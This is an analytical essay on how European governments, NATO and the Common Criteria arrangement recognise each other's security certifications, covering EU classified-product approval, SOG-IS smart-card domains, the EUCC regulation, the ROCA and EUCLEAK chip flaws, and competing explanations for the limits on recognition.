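Other member states also depend on the producing state after approval. Under the 2026 policy, that state's authority alone is responsible for assessing the risk when a product needs urgent restriction or withdrawal, and it should warn users and suggest workarounds. Once the producing state sets a date for ending its national approval, the EU approval ends with it. The Council's Security Committee can recommend a change on its own initiative only in exceptional cases and after consulting the producing state. This arrangement seems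 hard to reconcile with a general distrust of foreign authorities, because the other governments insist on a second opinion at the start but then leave most of the continuing judgement to the first evaluator.

A 2025 example gives an idea of how long the final approval step takes. In the Council of the European Union's *Recommendation to the Council*, dated 10 March 2025, the Secretariat asked the Council to approve a product that had passed its second evaluation. The product was probably the Italian CM2100IP-F encryptor, which BSI had evaluated after the Italian authority, because it is the only one on the list with Council approval that month. The Council approved it on 27 March. The evaluations no doubt took much longer.

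Products from non-EU manufacturers need an interim approval, which a member state or EU institution can request. Products that lack national approval or a second evaluation can also use this route. The requester must explain why no EU-approved product will do, how it will reduce the risk and when it plans to switch to an EU product. Interim approvals last at most 12 months by default, and the Council does not publish them.

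A British product illustrates how much this depends on membership. The 2018 edition of the Council of the European Union's *List of Approved Cryptographic Products with completed Second-Party Evaluation* included HANNIBAL, an encryptor for ISDN telephone lines. CESG and then a French authority had evaluated it, and the Council had approved it for SECRET information in 2005. It is missing from the January 2026 list. It may have been dropped because ISDN is becoming obsolete, but a German ISDN encryptor first approved in 2004 is still listed. The United Kingdom's departure from the EU is at least as plausible a reason. If that was the reason, the product was removed without anyone finding a fault in it or in either evaluation.

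### NATO

NATO has a comparable procedure for its own classified information. Its Military Committee approves encryption products for information at NATO SECRET and above, and a NATO agency called SECAN evaluates them. At lower classifications, a member country's own authority can approve a product. The EU also leaves more to national approval at lower classifications, but it assigns the further evaluation to another member state instead of a common agency.

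The EU's rules do allow one form of outside recognition, and NATO is an obvious candidate for it. Under the 2013 decision, the Council of the European Union may accept a non-EU state's or international organisation's whole process for evaluating, selecting and approving encryption products. It then treats products approved through that process as approved for EU information, with no second evaluation by an EU member.

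This goes further than anything in the Common Criteria arrangement in one respect, since the Council would accept a foreign decision about classified use. But the acceptance covers only EU information released to that state or organisation. NATO, for example, may use NATO-approved equipment to protect a classified document the EU gives it, but an EU institution cannot use the same equipment for its internal secrets on that basis. The recipient must also be covered by an agreement or arrangement on protecting the information, and the EU arranges visits to check the protection works. The Council decides case by case what to release, so it can limit its exposure by sending less.

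### One encryption device, two buyers

Suppose a German company makes a device that encrypts traffic between two offices. BSI certifies it at EAL2, which is within the recognition ceiling. A Spanish tax office and the Spanish defence ministry both want to buy it, and each asks whether the German certificate is enough.

Suppose Spain's tax office wants to send taxpayers' records between Madrid and Seville. If the records carry no classification or protective marking, the second sentence of Article 3 does not apply, and Spain should give the certificate the same weight as one of its own. That could change if Spanish rules required a protective marking on tax records. The arrangement makes an exception for markings "equivalent" to a security classification, but does not make clear how serious a marking must be to count. Spain would then have an argument for refusing the certificate, even though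 the records were no more sensitive than before.

If the defence ministry's network carries only public recruitment material, the ministry is in the same position as the tax office. If the network carries military plans, Spain may decline to recognise the certificate and have its own authority examine the device. That refusal would not affect the tax office's purchase.

EU secrets complicate this further, because the EU rules may let the ministry protect them with a device that Spain would want to test before using it for its own secrets.

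| Buyer and use | Position of the German certificate | What else the device needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office, unmarked records | Spain should recognise it | Whatever the buyer's purchasing rules require |
| Defence ministry, public material | Spain should recognise it | Whatever the buyer's purchasing rules require |
| Defence ministry, Spanish classified plans | Spain may decline to recognise it | Approval under Spain's national rules |
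| Defence ministry, EU RESTRICTED information on a Spanish network | Not sufficient | Approval by Spain's authority, or EU approval |
| Defence ministry, EU SECRET information | Not sufficient | German approval, a second evaluation in another member state and Council approval |

In the last case, the second evaluation might take place in the Netherlands. The Spanish ministry would then protect EU SECRET information with a device that no Spanish evaluator had tested, even though Spain could require its own test before using the device for Spanish secrets.

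A higher ceiling would not help the company sell to the defence ministry. Even if the members raised the ceiling to EAL7 and the company obtained a certificate at that level, Spain could still decline the certificate for the military plans. Deleting Article 3 would not help the company sell to the tax office if the office wanted recognised assurance above EAL2 under the Common Criteria arrangement.

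In reality the two buyers may well end up with different devices. The German company secunet makes a family of network encryptors called SINA, and the EU list has separate entries for versions at each of the three lower classifications. BSI and the Dutch agency evaluated both the L3 Box S, which the Secretary-General approved for RESTRICTED information in February 2025, and the L3 Box H, which the Council approved for SECRET information that October. Under its entry, another secunet product, SINA Workflow, can be used to separate users within a system that holds information up to SECRET, so that staff see only what they need, but not to protect EU classified information crossing an unprotected network.

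## SOG-IS and the EUCC: how Europe recognised certificates above the ceiling

The EU has a second government repeat the evaluation of products that protect EU classified information. For other products, a group of European governments accept each other's deepest evaluations without repeating them, though, with few exceptions, only for certain kinds of hardware. They first set these terms in the SOG-IS agreement of 2010, and the terms are now part of the EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria certification scheme.

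### A lower limit with an exception

European governments recognised certificates above EAL4 before they had any special rules for hardware. According to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, eleven countries signed the first SOG-IS agreement, which took effect in March 1998 and covered certificates under ITSEC, an older European standard. Under the second agreement, from 1999, members recognised Common Criteria certificates up to EAL7 for any type of product if they came from the German, French or British certification bodies or, starting in January 2009, the Dutch one.

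The 2010 agreement was stricter. Government bodies from France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain, Finland and Norway signed it, and only countries in the EU or the European Free Trade Association may join. The agreement lowered the general limit to EAL4. Above that level, SOG-IS members recognise a certificate only if the product belongs to a technical domain (a product field with its own agreed test methods) and the certification body has qualified for that domain.

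BSI does not explain the change, but the growing number of certification bodies may have contributed. Certificates from three bodies were recognised in 1999, and from five when the new agreement took effect in April 2010. Italy's were added that December, and Sweden's and Norway's in May 2013. A few agencies that had worked together for years could probably judge each other's skill from experience, but a larger group needed a way for newcomers to prove theirs.

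The table shows how much of an EAL5 certificate Canadian and Finnish agencies should recognise. Canada belongs only to the Common Criteria arrangement, while Finland has signed all three European agreements. None of the products uses a collaborative profile.

| EAL5 certificate | Canadian agency | Finnish agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall, certified in Germany in 2005 | EAL4 | EAL5 |
| Firewall, certified in Germany in 2018 | EAL2 | EAL4 |
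| Smart-card chip, certified in Germany in 2018 | EAL2 | EAL5 |
| Smart-card chip, certified in Sweden in 2018 | EAL2 | EAL4 |

The Swedish chip's certificate is recognised only up to EAL4 because Sweden's certification body never qualified for smart cards, even though the Swedish laboratory may have done the same work as the German one.

### Why the members began with smart cards

The only domain in 2010 was "smart cards and similar devices". It covers products whose security depends heavily on specialised hardware, such as bank cards, the cards that record lorry drivers' hours and the security chips built into computers.

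An annex to the SOG-IS agreement explains why such products need separate treatment. An attacker can often get hold of the device itself, or of several copies to practise on, and the device may well contain secret keys. It therefore needs built-in defences, such as tamper detection or a coating that is hard to remove. Testing those defences requires costly equipment and staff who know how to use it. Development and production are also complicated, because one company may design the chip, another write its operating system and a third add the application, with production spread over several sites.

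These features also make smart cards unusually suitable for a common method. A passport chip and a bank card have different owners and uses, but an attacker faces much the same hardware in both. Operating systems had proved much harder to cover with one method because their architectures differ.

Members later added a second domain, "hardware devices with security boxes", which they were still preparing when BSI described the agreement. A security box is a physical casing designed to resist direct attack, as in payment terminals, smart meters and the modules where banks store their cryptographic keys. ANSSI's *International Agreements* lists France as qualified to EAL7 in both domains and gives EAL4 as the limit outside these domains.

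### How a certification body qualifies

Annex G.5 of the SOG-IS agreement sets out how a certification body earns recognition above EAL4.

1. The body applies to the Management Committee through the member government in its country. It names the domains and levels it wants. It must have held approved status at EAL4 for more than a year and have issued at least three certificates that members recognise.
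2. In the application, the body agrees to let foreign experts follow its work, to accept audits of its own premises and its laboratories, and to analyse products that the Committee selects. If the assessing countries ask, it also pays the assessors' costs, whether or not it succeeds.
3. The Committee replies within two months and sets the procedure. Normally this includes shadow certification in each domain, on the same lines as for EAL4.
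4. The Committee assesses how well the body and its laboratories find vulnerabilities in products of that type. It may send experts to visit the laboratories and question the staff. It may also choose products and have the applicant analyse them against the agreed attack methods.
5. The experts report within a month of finishing. The Committee aims to decide within another two months, and can accept the body for a lower level or fewer domains than it asked for. If it rejects the application, it should summarise its reasons and the main evidence.

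The vulnerability analysis in the fourth step addresses a weakness of shadow certification. Experts who follow an evaluation see whether the laboratory works carefully, but a careful laboratory can still miss a serious flaw. If the Committee picks a chip that established laboratories have already attacked, the assessors know roughly what a competent newcomer should find. Because the Committee picks the product, the applicant cannot choose one that suits it.

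But the Committee has a lot of discretion. It must assess the applicant's skill at vulnerability analysis, but the audit and the test on selected products are tools it "may" use. It may also excuse applicants from part of the procedure if they have already qualified under another international agreement. So two bodies with the same status may have faced rather different examinations.

The French, German, British and Dutch bodies held smart-card status from the day the agreement took effect. Under the previous agreement, members had recognised certificates from the same four bodies up to EAL7. They seem to have kept their position because of their record, while later applicants had to pass the formal test. Spain, the first of these, was already a candidate in January 2010, but other members did not recognise its smart-card certificates until May 2013. ANSSI lists ten signatories but only five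 bodies qualified for smart cards.

By default, the experts who test an applicant come from countries that already hold status in the same domain. This is sensible, since few other people could judge the work, but it gives established members considerable influence over who joins them. If no suitable country exists, experts from another domain can do the testing.

### The shared attack methods

Of the documents that SOG-IS members must use for smart cards, two do the most to make results comparable: a catalogue of attack methods and a guide to rating how difficult an attack is. The catalogue was already at version 1.5 and the rating guide at version 2.7 when the 2010 agreement took effect. A working group of technical experts from the member countries keeps both up to date.

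In general terms, the catalogue covers ways of physically opening a chip, disturbing it while it calculates, and extracting secret data from signals such as power consumption. The rating guide then scores each attack. The score is higher if the attack takes longer or needs rarer expertise, more inside knowledge of the product, more samples or more expensive equipment. The total shows how capable an attacker would have to be, and the laboratory compares this with the level the product is claimed to resist.

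Laboratories need both documents to reach comparable verdicts. Without the catalogue, a French laboratory might routinely try an attack that a Spanish one didn't know about. Even if both extracted the same key, they could disagree about the verdict without the ratings, because one thought a criminal could carry out the attack and the other thought it needed a state's resources.

The catalogue is confidential because it would also help attackers. It is open only to certification bodies, their licensed laboratories, and specialists from chip and card makers who take part in the technical work. The rating guide is public, so a buyer can find out how a laboratory rated an attack, but not the full list of attacks it was expected to try.

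The SOG-IS preamble says that even carefully written criteria "cannot cover every eventuality" and that evaluators will often need professional judgement. The Common Criteria members responded to uneven judgement by recognising less of the work that depends on it. For smart cards, the Europeans wrote down what good evaluators knew and then tested whether newcomers could apply it. This takes years of joint work on each family of products, which is probably why they have completed so few domains.

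It also carries a risk. Laboratories that work from the same catalogue are likely to overlook the same things.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Two flaws in certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon give some idea of how serious that risk is. Researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed the first, known as ROCA, in October 2017. It affected RSA, a widely used form of encryption in which the owner publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. The secret key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody should be able to guess. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which greatly reduced the number of possible primes. For common key lengths, an attacker with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one, without physical access to the device.

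The faulty software was in use by 2012, so the flaw went unnoticed for at least five years. The researchers found it in identity cards, passports, computer security chips and login tokens, and estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. Some of these devices held certificates at EAL5 with additional requirements. Estonia suspended the electronic functions of roughly 750,000 identity cards until their holders could update them.

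EUCLEAK, the second flaw, became public in September 2024. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, found that one step in Infineon's software for digital signatures took slightly more or less time depending on a secret number. An attacker who opened the device and recorded its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes could recover the secret key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a popular login token, and found the same weakness in other Infineon chips. By his count, the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the two highest grades of vulnerability testing.

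EUCLEAK is less dangerous than ROCA for most users, because the attacker needs the device, specialised equipment and considerable skill. But it casts more doubt on the shared methods, because it belongs to a well-known family of attacks that smart-card laboratories routinely test for, and the evaluators still missed it. ROCA was a mathematical weakness in how the chip made its keys, and the researchers discovered it by studying large numbers of keys, which laboratories don't normally do when testing a chip.

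International recognition extended the effect of the missed finding, although it did not cause either flaw. BSI certified Infineon's chips, and other SOG-IS members gave those certificates the same weight as their own. The rules for composite products extended the effect further, because a laboratory evaluating a card built on a certified chip relies on the chip's evaluation instead of repeating it. A French certificate for a finished card could therefore depend on a German laboratory's work on the chip.

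Separate national evaluations probably would not have prevented this. If about 80 evaluations missed EUCLEAK, a few more using the same methods would probably have missed it too. A different method might have done better. In both cases, the people who found the flaw were working outside the certification process.

In *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents*, Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, called the ROCA affair a "revelation" that a product's security may erode over time. It argued that SOG-IS certificates show only that a product met the requirements on the day of certification. The SOG-IS agreement did not require anyone to monitor the product afterwards, and national practice varied.

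This describes the certificates fairly, but its account of ROCA is generous. Infineon's software made weak keys from the start, and nobody noticed until 2017. Monitoring would shorten the time between discovery and repair, but would not necessarily help a laboratory find the flaw earlier.

The association's point about product lifetimes is stronger. In its example, a passport maker introduces certified software a year after certification, uses it in production for three years and issues passports valid for ten, so the last passport expires 14 years after the laboratory's examination. The association suggested software updates and shorter validity periods for identity documents. Its members would presumably sell more chips if passports expired sooner, but that doesn't change the 14-year figure.

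### From an agreement to a regulation

The EU has since replaced the agreement with binding rules for its own members. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EUCC under the Cybersecurity Act, a 2019 law that provides a framework for EU-wide certification. The regulation has applied in full since 27 February 2025. It binds every member state directly, whereas SOG-IS members only "plan to" recognise each other's certificates. Vendors can still choose whether to apply for a certificate, according to *EUCC Certification Scheme* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Other EU laws may make a certificate compulsory for particular products.

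The EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how hard the laboratory tried to break the product. This is measured on a five-step Common Criteria scale called AVA_VAN. Steps 1 and 2 count as substantial, and steps 3 to 5 as high. *EUCC versus CCRA/SOGIS* (Carrió, 2024), a set of slides from a commercial testing laboratory, matches substantial to EAL1 to EAL3 and high to EAL4 to EAL7. Most of the EUCC's high level therefore lies above the Common Criteria arrangement's usual ceiling of EAL2.

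The two scales do not always match, however, because vendors may add a stricter vulnerability test to a lower EAL. European and national rules for electronic identity documents require at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN step 5, according to Eurosmart. Someone who knew only that a passport chip was certified at EAL4 would badly underestimate how hard the laboratory had attacked it.

The EUCC also ties the level to risk, which the EAL scale alone does not. The applicant must describe the product's intended use and the associated risks, and the certification body checks that the chosen level fits those risks. A vendor may not assess its own product at either level.

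### Who may issue the higher certificates

Under the Cybersecurity Act, each country's national cybersecurity certification authority issues certificates at level high, unless it delegates the task to another certification body or approves each certificate before that body issues it. In either case the certification body needs authorisation. The authority interviews its staff, reviews at least one pilot certification and checks that the body can protect sensitive information. Laboratories go through a similar process with a pilot evaluation, and must show that they can test whether a product resists attackers with significant skills and resources.

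This allows private companies to do work that both the SOG-IS agreement and the 2014 Common Criteria arrangement barred them from doing. A private body can now issue even a "high" certificate, and a government authority is accountable for allowing it to do so.

The conditions are stricter for AVA_VAN steps 4 and 5, the deepest vulnerability testing. A certification body can certify a product at those steps in three situations:

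- The product belongs to one of the two technical domains, and the laboratory follows that domain's documents.
- An approved protection profile covers the product and specifies the test method.
- Neither is likely to exist in the foreseeable future, and the case is exceptional. The national authority must then approve the reasons and the proposed method before anyone issues a certificate. It also reports the case to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, on which the member states sit, and must take the utmost account of any opinion the group gives.

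A company with an unusual product can therefore still get a deep evaluation that all member states recognise, which the SOG-IS agreement did not allow. But the exception is narrow, and under the rules an agreed method is still the normal basis for recognition at this depth, as it was for the SOG-IS members.

The list of domains has hardly grown. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), adopted that December, still had the same two. It updated many of their supporting documents, including the guides to rating attacks in both domains, but evaluations already under way could continue with the earlier versions. Two chips certified in the same month may therefore have faced different tests, although the certification report must state which version the laboratory used.

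### Peer assessment and later flaws

Under the EUCC, certification bodies that issue certificates at the high assurance level must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. The Common Criteria arrangement and the SOG-IS agreement both made such checks voluntary. At least two experts from certification bodies in different member states review the body's procedures and analyse at least two of its evaluations at that level. They normally visit the body. If the assessment covers a technical domain, they also visit the laboratories and question the evaluators about attack methods.

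Their report goes to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which can set a deadline for correcting faults. If the certification body misses the deadline, the group may publish a negative opinion and the report, with any sensitive information removed. A published opinion would probably damage a certification body more than anything in the older agreements, under which problems were normally discussed privately in committee.

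The regulation also includes much of the monitoring that the industry had found missing from SOG-IS. Certificates normally last no more than five years. Each year, national authorities check a sample of at least 4% of them. A vendor that learns of a possible vulnerability has to investigate it, and has to report it if it probably affects the certificate. If the vendor can't fix a flaw that the evaluation should have excluded, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

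Two of these duties would matter in another case like ROCA. A chip maker that finds a potential flaw must tell the holders of certificates for products built on the chip. National authorities must also pass information to each other and to ENISA, so a warning can follow the same route as the certificate. A certification body tells its national authority about the flaw's impact and the changes the product needs, but not how to exploit the flaw. The authority can use its investigative powers to find out more.

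Withdrawing a certificate has limited effect on products already in use. When a passport chip loses its certificate, the passports that contain it stay in circulation, and the issuing government has to decide whether to update them, restrict their use or replace them.

### National security and the end of the old certificates

The Cybersecurity Act does not affect the member states' powers over public security, defence and national security. A state can therefore still demand its own approval for equipment that protects its secrets, much as it could under Article 3 of the SOG-IS agreement. The Act's reservation is broader in one way, because it covers whole areas of state activity, whether or not the information involved is classified. It is less clear how far a government could use this reservation to reject a certificate for an ordinary civilian product.

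National Common Criteria schemes in the EU stopped applying to products the EUCC covers on 27 February 2025. Evaluations already under way could continue if the certification body finished by 27 February 2026. Certificates issued in time remain valid until they expire, so some will stay in circulation for some years. If a vendor has one reviewed, any replacement must be an EUCC certificate.

### The United Kingdom and other countries outside the EU

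The drafters knew early on that the new scheme would complicate relations with other countries. When ENISA consulted SOG-IS members about replacing their agreement, they raised the new scheme's relationship with the Common Criteria arrangement and with non-EU countries in the European Economic Area, such as Norway. ENISA's *Transitioning Existing Certification Schemes to the Emerging EU Certification Framework* (2019) listed this among the main open issues.

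The EUCC regulation leaves recognition of non-EU certificates to formal agreements between the EU and the country concerned. That country needs an independent public authority with powers to investigate and impose penalties, a separate accreditation body, and procedures for handling vulnerabilities and complaints. For certificates at the "high" assurance level, it must also have a public certification authority whose work is equivalent to that of its EU counterparts, and the agreement must set up a joint mechanism equivalent to peer assessment. Member states may keep their existing arrangements for a limited period, but the regulation gives no end date.

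These conditions go well beyond what the Common Criteria arrangement requires. For example, its members do not have to fine anyone who misuses a certificate. Carrió reported in October 2024 that the EU had no recognition agreement under the new rules, and that the existing arrangement might not be legally acceptable as a substitute. ENISA and the American scheme, NIAP, had committed to working on the problem together.

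The United Kingdom's certification body was one of the original four for smart cards, and ANSSI's list still includes it. But the EUCC treats the United Kingdom as a third country because it has left the EU. The practical loss is probably small for now, because British chip makers have had to use foreign certification bodies since 2019. To certify chips for the European market again, the United Kingdom would need an agreement with the EU that covered level high.

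By contrast, Norway could come under the scheme by adopting the EU legislation, without negotiating a separate recognition agreement. It signed the 2010 agreement without belonging to the EU, but it is part of the European Economic Area, and the EU has marked the regulation as relevant to that area.

The legal framework may change again. In early 2026 the European Parliament and the Council were considering a proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing, *Regulatory Outlook*.

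### A shorter route between France and Germany

France and Germany have their own agreement for quicker evaluations, the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates*, which their agencies renewed in May 2024. It covers one certification process in each country, CSPN in France and BSZ in Germany. Both are based on a European standard for evaluations with a fixed time budget.

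The default budget is 25 person-days, though an ordinary evaluation may use as few as 15 or as many as 50. Cryptography in the product's main security functions adds ten more. The vendor may not change the product during the evaluation, even to fix a bug. This keeps costs predictable and ensures that the laboratory's findings all concern the same version.

Even in a short evaluation, laboratories have to analyse vulnerabilities, carry out penetration tests and examine the cryptography, and the two countries require the skills needed for the Cybersecurity Act's "high" assurance level. But a laboratory may not be able to try all its ideas on a complicated product in 25 days.

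The two agencies can recognise each other's certificates without a shared catalogue for each type of product. They meet at least once a year to compare methods and difficulties, and can write joint notes on how to evaluate particular products. If either country requires its own special method for a product, it may refuse the other's certificate. Each agency publishes a list of its special methods, so a vendor can check before paying for an evaluation.

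The agreement runs for two years, and the agencies intended to make it permanent if the cooperation went well. It could later admit other EU or European Free Trade Association countries, but only if both France and Germany agreed.

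## Four explanations of why recognition stops

The Common Criteria arrangement of 2000 gave no reason for stopping recognition at EAL4, and neither did the SOG-IS members when they chose the same general limit in 2010. Neither group explained the exception for classified use in Article 3. Secrecy could explain the limit, since evaluators at the higher levels read source code and study how to break the product, and several of the agencies that signed the agreements belonged to the intelligence world.

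Besides secrecy, there are three plausible explanations. Some members may lack the competence to do or check deep evaluations. Deep evaluations may give results that are too hard to compare and take too long. Or governments may want their own verdict, or their own industry, in sensitive purchases. Any good explanation has to fit five facts:

1. In 2014 the Common Criteria members lowered their general ceiling from EAL4 to EAL2.
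2. In the vision statement behind that change, they planned to base recognition on an "achievable common level".
3. The SOG-IS members recognise smart-card certificates up to EAL7.
4. A certification body has to prove its competence before other SOG-IS members recognise its certificates above EAL4.
5. The classified-use exception applies at every level, including EAL1.

The third and fourth facts need qualifying. BSI's history of the agreements shows that in 2010 the SOG-IS members kept the limit for smart cards at EAL7 and lowered it for other products, rather than lifting a limit for smart cards. Only certification bodies that applied later faced the formal test of competence.

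### Secrecy

A certificate at EAL6 means that a laboratory expects the product to resist a highly capable attacker. A foreign government can judge that properly only if it knows which attacks the laboratory tried. Some of the best attacks may be ones that an intelligence agency discovered and still uses. The agency risks losing the use of these attacks if it shares them, but it cannot otherwise find out whether a foreign laboratory would have tried them. It may well prefer to do the deepest evaluations itself, and American practice seems consistent with this. According to UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated lecture slides, independent laboratories in the United States tested products up to EAL4, and only the NSA tested at EAL5 and higher.

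If secrecy set the limit on recognition, the limit should lie near the assurance level where evaluators start to need secret attack methods, and it should move when governments become more or less willing to share them. The 2014 change does not fit this explanation, because the members withdrew recognition from EAL3 and EAL4, where the laboratory hardly needs an intelligence agency's best methods to test the product against an attacker of basic or slightly better than basic strength.

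Members had recognised EAL4 certificates for 14 years while normally exchanging only public reports, so a new member gained no access to anyone's source code or attack methods by recognising a certificate. This weakens a possible defence of the secrecy explanation, that any shared secret would have reached more governments because membership had doubled since 2000, from 13 countries to 26. Members also still allow collaborative profiles to include requirements from EAL4, and reading source code exposes the same secrets whether or not a profile requires it.

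Smart cards fit this explanation even less well. Their evaluators use a confidential catalogue of attacks, yet smart cards are where European governments recognise each other's most thorough evaluations. ENISA's list of those who may receive the sensitive documents even included companies applying for an evaluation and card issuers that rely on certificates in their own approvals. The SOG-IS members were evidently willing to share dangerous knowledge with private companies, as long as they controlled who received it.

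Governments that issue no certificates may join the SOG-IS working group as observers without ever taking the test of competence, and according to ENISA they then receive all its papers. This is evidence against seeing the test as a way to vet people before they receive the catalogue.

Outsiders cannot rule out that intelligence agencies kept their best attacks out of the catalogue. Secrecy probably also helps explain why the group that shares the catalogue is small and European. But it concerns the terms on which governments exchange attack methods, and does not explain the drop from EAL4 to EAL2.

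Secrecy seems a more natural explanation for the classified-use exception, but the information being protected is the buyer's. At EAL1 the laboratory tests the product much as any customer would receive it, so it learns little worth hiding. A government that refuses an EAL1 certificate for a military network is worried about what an enemy could read if the product failed.

### Competence

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, members recognise certificates from every approved certification body on the same terms. They can therefore safely recognise evaluations only up to the level that the weakest body can handle. Each country that starts issuing certificates makes it more likely that at least one body cannot supervise a proper EAL4 evaluation. Lowering the maximum recognised level protects buyers from that body's mistakes without anyone having to name it.

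Helmut Kurth of atsec (2013) came close to this view. He considered the management of the arrangement "bound to fail" because nobody had specified the technical competence that national schemes and laboratories needed, and because the procedures for overseeing them were too limited to produce comparable results. He had raised the same points in a talk in Cannes in April 2012, five months before the members agreed on their vision statement. Kurth did not speak for any government, so his talk is evidence that people in the field were discussing the problem, but only weak evidence of why the members acted.

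The best documentary evidence comes from Europe. Under the Common Criteria arrangement of 2000, certification bodies licensed only laboratories they judged technically competent. Afterwards, they had to ensure that the laboratories stayed impartial, applied the criteria correctly and protected confidential information. In 2010 the SOG-IS members added a fourth continuing duty, to make sure that laboratories "have and maintain the required technical competencies". They also made the entry test for ordinary recognition harder by having foreign experts follow two evaluations instead of one and requiring the applicant to put forward at least one at EAL4. For recognition above EAL4, the members demanded "additional proof of competencies" in Article 2 of their agreement.

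Smaller countries can also find it hard to sustain the effort. New Zealand ran a joint certification programme with Australia for many years but gave up its status as an issuing country in October 2021. According to the announcement on the Common Criteria website, the change would better reflect New Zealand's level of effort. Nothing in it suggested that the country's evaluators lacked skill.

But competence alone cannot explain what the members did in 2014. Every new issuing body had already passed shadow certification at EAL3 or EAL4. If some bodies had since become careless, the members could have pressed for new assessments and stopped recognising any that failed. Instead, they lowered the recognition ceiling for all of them, including the German and French bodies, whose smart-card certificates other Europeans accept up to EAL7.

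The European change of 2010 creates the same difficulty, because the limit for BSI's firewall certificates fell to EAL4 even though its evaluators had not become worse at examining firewalls. The members had agreed attack methods for smart cards but none for firewalls, so a laboratory could not get its deeper work on firewalls recognised, however good it was.

Doubts about competence explain the exception even less well. A member may refuse a certificate for classified use even if it comes from one of the most experienced agencies in the arrangement and covers only EAL1. Germany and the Netherlands accept each other's smart-card evaluations at EAL7 but re-evaluate each other's encryption products before the EU uses them for classified information.

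### Comparability and cost

Two competent laboratories can examine the same firewall at EAL4 and reach different results. If the German evaluator happens to study the part of the source code that contains a flaw, and the Japanese evaluator studies another part, the firewall fails in Germany and gets a certificate in Japan. A buyer who treats the two laboratories' certificates as equal is therefore making a mistake. The problem is smaller at EAL2, where evaluators do less open-ended searching, and smaller still when a protection profile prescribes the tests.

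ENISA explained that the common evaluation method makes results more repeatable, but many of the criteria need expert judgement and background knowledge, which are harder to keep consistent. Above EAL5, the method does not cover the work on development, testing and vulnerability analysis, so evaluators have to consult their national scheme. Two countries could therefore follow the rules and still evaluate products differently. The SOG-IS members wrote extra guidance to fill this gap.

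The security vendor Owl Cyber Defense makes the same complaint in *Common Criteria Evaluation Assurance Level and Data Diodes*, adding that consistency is especially difficult across 17 member organisations. Its wording is almost identical to ENISA's. The two probably drew on a common text, so they should not count as independent sources.

Comparability is also the reason the members themselves gave. In the CCRA's vision statement, they said they wanted evaluation results to be "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective". When the Management Committee published the statement, it recorded that all nations agreed the new profiles would help achieve this.

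The next point in the statement refers to "the achievable common level of the cPPs", the collaborative protection profiles. The members probably meant the depth at which governments, vendors and laboratories could agree on affordable, repeatable tests, because the phrase describes the profiles and directly follows the sentence about comparable and cost-effective results. Without that context, "achievable common level" could mean the level that every member's laboratories are able to reach, which would support the competence explanation.

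The members' own account calls for some caution, because a government that has lost confidence in another member's laboratories is unlikely to announce it in a joint statement. It might politely refer to "comparable results" instead. When the members cite comparability, they may therefore mean a mixture of the two problems. Their remedy still suggests that a few weak laboratories were not their main worry. They put most of their effort into writing common tests, whereas a group with that worry would have tightened its inspections first.

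Cost played a part as well, and had done so from the beginning. In a bulletin for the US standards institute NIST, Toth (2000) described the assurance levels as a scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. In the preamble of the same year, the Common Criteria members promised to work on cheaper packages of requirements and to drop those that added little assurance. The UT Austin slides give an idea of the sums involved:

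| Level | Cost of evaluation | Duration |
|---|---:|---:|
| EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

These figures do not by themselves explain a recognition ceiling. If anything, they support a higher one, since a vendor that has spent $750,000 on an evaluation has far more to gain from avoiding a second one than a vendor that has spent $100,000. Cost makes more sense as a motive if the members wanted fewer EAL4 evaluations altogether. Ending recognition above EAL2 for security targets that vendors wrote themselves removed one reason to pay for such evaluations and gave vendors a reason to use the profiles. This motive is an inference, but it fits the members' stated wish to get secure products to customers quickly and at a reasonable price.

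A more serious objection is that judgement was already a problem in 2000. The drafters wrote in the preamble that applying the criteria would often require judgement, and they accepted EAL4 anyway. Experience had probably changed their minds by 2012, given the complaints that buyers and vendors had built up.

Some critics of the system had complaints other than inconsistency. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a critic named Shapiro called the American scheme fundamentally sound apart from its lack of a feedback loop, but thought the evidence so far suggested "a waste of time and resources". Even if every laboratory had reached the same verdict, he would still have doubted whether the verdicts were worth having.

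The two governments that objected to the EAL2 limit evidently found the comparability argument insufficient, and presumably thought foreign certificates at EAL3 and EAL4 were still good enough to recognise. Industry was divided too. Kurth was scathing a year after the vision statement, but *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, by the consultancy Corsec, reported from the September 2013 conference that the field was "finally coming together" after several years of difficult transition.

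### National control

A government may trust a foreign laboratory, understand its methods and agree with its results, but still want to decide for itself because it alone bears the loss if the product fails. It may also want to keep its own laboratories and manufacturers in business so that it does not depend on foreign suppliers in a crisis. If these concerns set the limits of recognition, the limits should depend on what a product is bought for, and little on the depth or quality of the evaluation.

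The classified-use exception has this form, since it depends on the buyer's purpose and applies even when no one faults the evaluation. The drafters did not state their motive, but in the 2000 preamble they wrote that recognition involves "decisions and commitments that are specific to government". EU practice strengthens the inference about their motive, since even a competent foreign evaluator cannot accept the remaining risk for the authority responsible for a classified system.

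The EU's conditions for interim approval of foreign encryption products also favour home industry. It is harder to tell how far the drafters of Article 3 had their own manufacturers in mind.

National preferences probably contributed to the lower ceiling as well. atsec reported that more than one country announced at the 2012 Paris conference that it was moving away from the EAL packages. The American scheme now requires an approved profile for every new certification and, according to Owl Cyber Defense, no longer uses the levels. A foreign EAL4 certificate based on the vendor's own security target was of little use to these governments in purchasing, and the lower ceiling freed them from having to recognise it at that level.

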